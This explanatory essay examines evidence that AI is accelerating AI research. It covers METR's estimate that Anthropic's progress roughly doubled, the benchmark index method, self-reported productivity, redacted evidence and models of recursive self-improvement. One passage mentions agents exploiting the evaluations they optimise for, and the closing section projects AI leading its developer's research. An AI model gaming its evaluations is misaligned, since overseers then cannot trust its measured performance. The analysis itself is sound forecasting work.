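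Something still has to identify the successful results, as the scoring server did in the weak-to-strong project. Suppose two of a hundred machine-written papers are good, and the automated reviewer errs at the same rates as it did on the conference papers, where it rejected 17 percent of those the conference had accepted. It would pass one or two of the good papers and about 51 of the bad ones, so an expert would have to read more than fifty papers to find the good ones. Generating many ideas can replace good judgment about which ideas to propose only if checking them is accurate and takes little effort.

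Another reply is that AI development may not need much open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues accept this possibility but say nobody knows how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on such research. Agents have already produced faster kernels, better settings and cleaner training methods, all of which can be scored. Wen and colleagues expect the main work in alignment to shift from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise for without exploiting them. A researcher who writes a good test can leave the search for solutions to agents, but must still choose what to test.

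Gundlach and colleagues credit two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, with most of the gain in the training efficiency of language models. Both changes lowered a measurable loss, so an automatic test could have confirmed them once somebody had proposed them. But people proposed both, and Ning and colleagues' agents did not come up with anything as new as the transformer.

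## How much AI has sped up AI development inside the laboratories

An agent that fails at open-ended research can still save researchers a lot of work. The companies that build language models use them every day to write code, launch experiments and sort through results. Several companies say this has made their research much faster, but for a long time outsiders could not check that claim.

The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models and takes no payment from their developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed Anthropic employees about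 fifteen times and studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

### Two years of progress in one

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The team disagreed internally and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement behind the estimate is a benchmark index on which the scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

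METR saw Anthropic's figures on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration in scores. More compute may still have produced much of the progress, but compute did not start growing faster when the scores did.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

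Anthropic's staff told METR that models speed up the work mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

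### How the index works

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-term progress, because early models score near 0 and later ones near 100 percent. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes as placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. A simple version of the formula is

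expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D))).

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how sharply scores rise with ability. As an example, let k = 0.1 and let three models have abilities of 150, 160 and 170.

| Benchmark | Ability 150 | Ability 160 | Ability 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 150 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Difficulty 170 | 12% | 27% | 50% |

The second improvement looks smaller than the first on the easier benchmark and larger on the harder one, but both are ten points on the index. Because the method fits all the abilities and difficulties together, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other results connect those benchmarks.

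In separate notes, hugobowne reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the two sets, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

The estimated acceleration also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. The lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If Anthropic's models gained 19 points in the last year and 10 points a year before that, the ratio is 1.9, but it falls to 1.4 if the true earlier rate was 13.6 points a year. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that its rate doubled.

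### Gradable tasks and messy ones

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Companies train models with automatic rewards on gradable tasks, so one would expect models to improve fastest on them. In the shadow evaluations, for instance, agents did the engineering well but showed poor research judgement.

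If a model's skill at gradable tasks improved twice as fast as before while its judgement improved at the old rate, an index made only of gradable tasks would show the rate of improvement doubling. An index that weighted both skills equally would show it rising by 50%.

An earlier acceleration had a different cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with laboratories' greater use of reinforcement learning. So a new training method can speed up progress even when AI does little of the research. In a related analysis, Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

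A single new model can also be mistaken for a new trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the jump that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and considered more compute and benchmark tuning as possible explanations. In May, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR was able to study several later models, and its access to Anthropic's compute data let it test the compute explanation directly.

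The index can also understate progress. METR notes that it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. An internal Anthropic model called Model 2 may be an example. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, about a month's progress, but did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Zvi guesses that the company left out general skills that an internal research model did not need.

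### Most of the key evidence is secret

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed evidence.

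Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

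Outsiders can't fully reproduce even the benchmark result, because it depends on unreleased models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model) had put the acceleration at 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

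METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The findings therefore moved the team away from its earlier view, which is one reason to trust its judgement.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because individual gains do not speed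 up the whole company by the same amount.

A year earlier, METR had found a large gap between how much developers thought AI sped up their work and its measured effect. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

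The developers could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they had to guess. The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown does not measure the effect of current models. The trial is still good evidence that sincere and skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

METR (2026) reported in February that newer models probably speed developers up, but its trial method had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some left out tasks that they might be randomly assigned to do without it. If these were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial would underestimate how much AI sped up their work.

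Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey about AI use around March 2026, METR (2026) found that people reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be right if, for example, a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, but only two are useful.

METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the sample size, question wording and coarse answer options in a survey of the company's staff. Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI assistance was worth as much to the company as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers that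 very unlikely.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but introduces another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that standard economic models then imply that each researcher's output more than doubled. A simple model of this kind is

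research output = Cᵃ × O¹⁻ᵃ,

where C is the amount of coding, O is all the other work, and a is the importance of coding. If C rises eightfold and O stays the same, output rises 2.8 times with a = ½ and 2 times with a = ⅓.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, useful coding has risen only fourfold, and the gains fall to 2 and 1.6. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

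### How the figures can all be true

In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

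The exact number matters because Anthropic uses thresholds to judge the risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. METR's later estimate of a twofold acceleration does not contradict this, because that estimate covers all causes. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone produced an acceleration of about 1.7 times. METR also had data on models that finished training as late as October.

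Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, also published in September, instead estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This estimate rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so rating errors could affect the result. If this work had taken 26 percent of people's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, since 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35. Claude can also speed up the other 74 percent without leading it.

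The reports of 12-fold productivity could also be consistent with a doubled pace of research, because research needs computing as well as labour. In the formula from Davidson's analysis of compute bottlenecks, with r at −0.4, six times as much labour makes research 2.1 times as fast, and 12 times as much makes it 2.6 times as fast.

On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model meets that threshold if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. A company could reach "High" without doubling its rate of progress, because giving every researcher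 an assistant adds labour but no chips.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, benchmark index | Growth since October 2025 compared with before, from all causes | 1.9 times |
| Calculation from METR's estimates | The part of a twofold pace due to AI | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's August report | Research speed with AI compared with none | Less than 2 times |
| R&D Automation Index, August | Share of research work led by Claude | 26 percent |
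| Staff polls, October | Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |
| OpenAI's rating, November | Usefulness of the model as a research assistant | "High" |

### General models or systems optimised for AI design

Most of this speed-up seems to come from general models that learned to code and to solve many kinds of problem, and that researchers use as assistants in their own work. This fits the general route to automating AI design better than the specialist one.

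The distinction is blurred because coding is both a skill that customers pay for and a large part of AI development. Training a model on programming tasks with automatic rewards therefore optimises part of AI design, even if its developers have other uses in mind. Anthropic's task of speeding up training code is closer to direct optimisation, because it scores the model on a piece of AI design. Model 2 might be closer still if Zvi is right about its purpose. But none of the figures in the table separates the benefit of general ability from that of training aimed at AI research.

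The figures also do not show that machines have taken over the choice of research questions. Suppose AI did 41 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the other 59 percent. Progress would be 1.7 times as fast, because 1 / 0.59 is about 1.7, but people could still choose every question and interpret every important result. The actual gains are probably spread across more tasks, but a speed-up of this size does not require machines with research taste.

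### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubling in the pace of AI development may be a one-time gain from a useful tool. If the tool helps by the same amount every year, progress stays twice as fast but doesn't keep accelerating. Recursive self-improvement requires each generation of models to speed up work on the next by more than that work gets harder.

Divide progress into steps of equal size. After each step, let the improved models do research s times as fast, and let the next step need h times as much work. Then

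time for the next step = time for the last step × h / s.

If s is 1.5 and h is 1.2, each step takes 80 percent as long as the one before. When the first step takes 12 months, all the steps together take less than 60 months, however many there are. Physical limits would eventually stop any real process from continuing like this. If s is 1.2 and h is 1.5, each step takes 25 percent longer than the last, and the fifth takes about 29 months.

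Chalmers's proportionality thesis concerns the same balance. METR's evidence gives some information about s, since AI now seems to speed up research considerably. It gives much less information about h, because problems may get harder later even if nothing is blocking progress now. Computing power also has to keep growing, because if s depends on running many more AI researchers and experiments, a slowdown in chip supply would reduce s.

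METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, as they would in a self-sustaining loop. But the record is so short that one unusually good model could change the apparent trend. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October.

Some forecasters have underestimated the effect. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear.

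Zvi also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work already done. Laboratories are likely to hand over well-specified tasks first, so the last tasks may be harder, especially if they include choosing what to work on. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.
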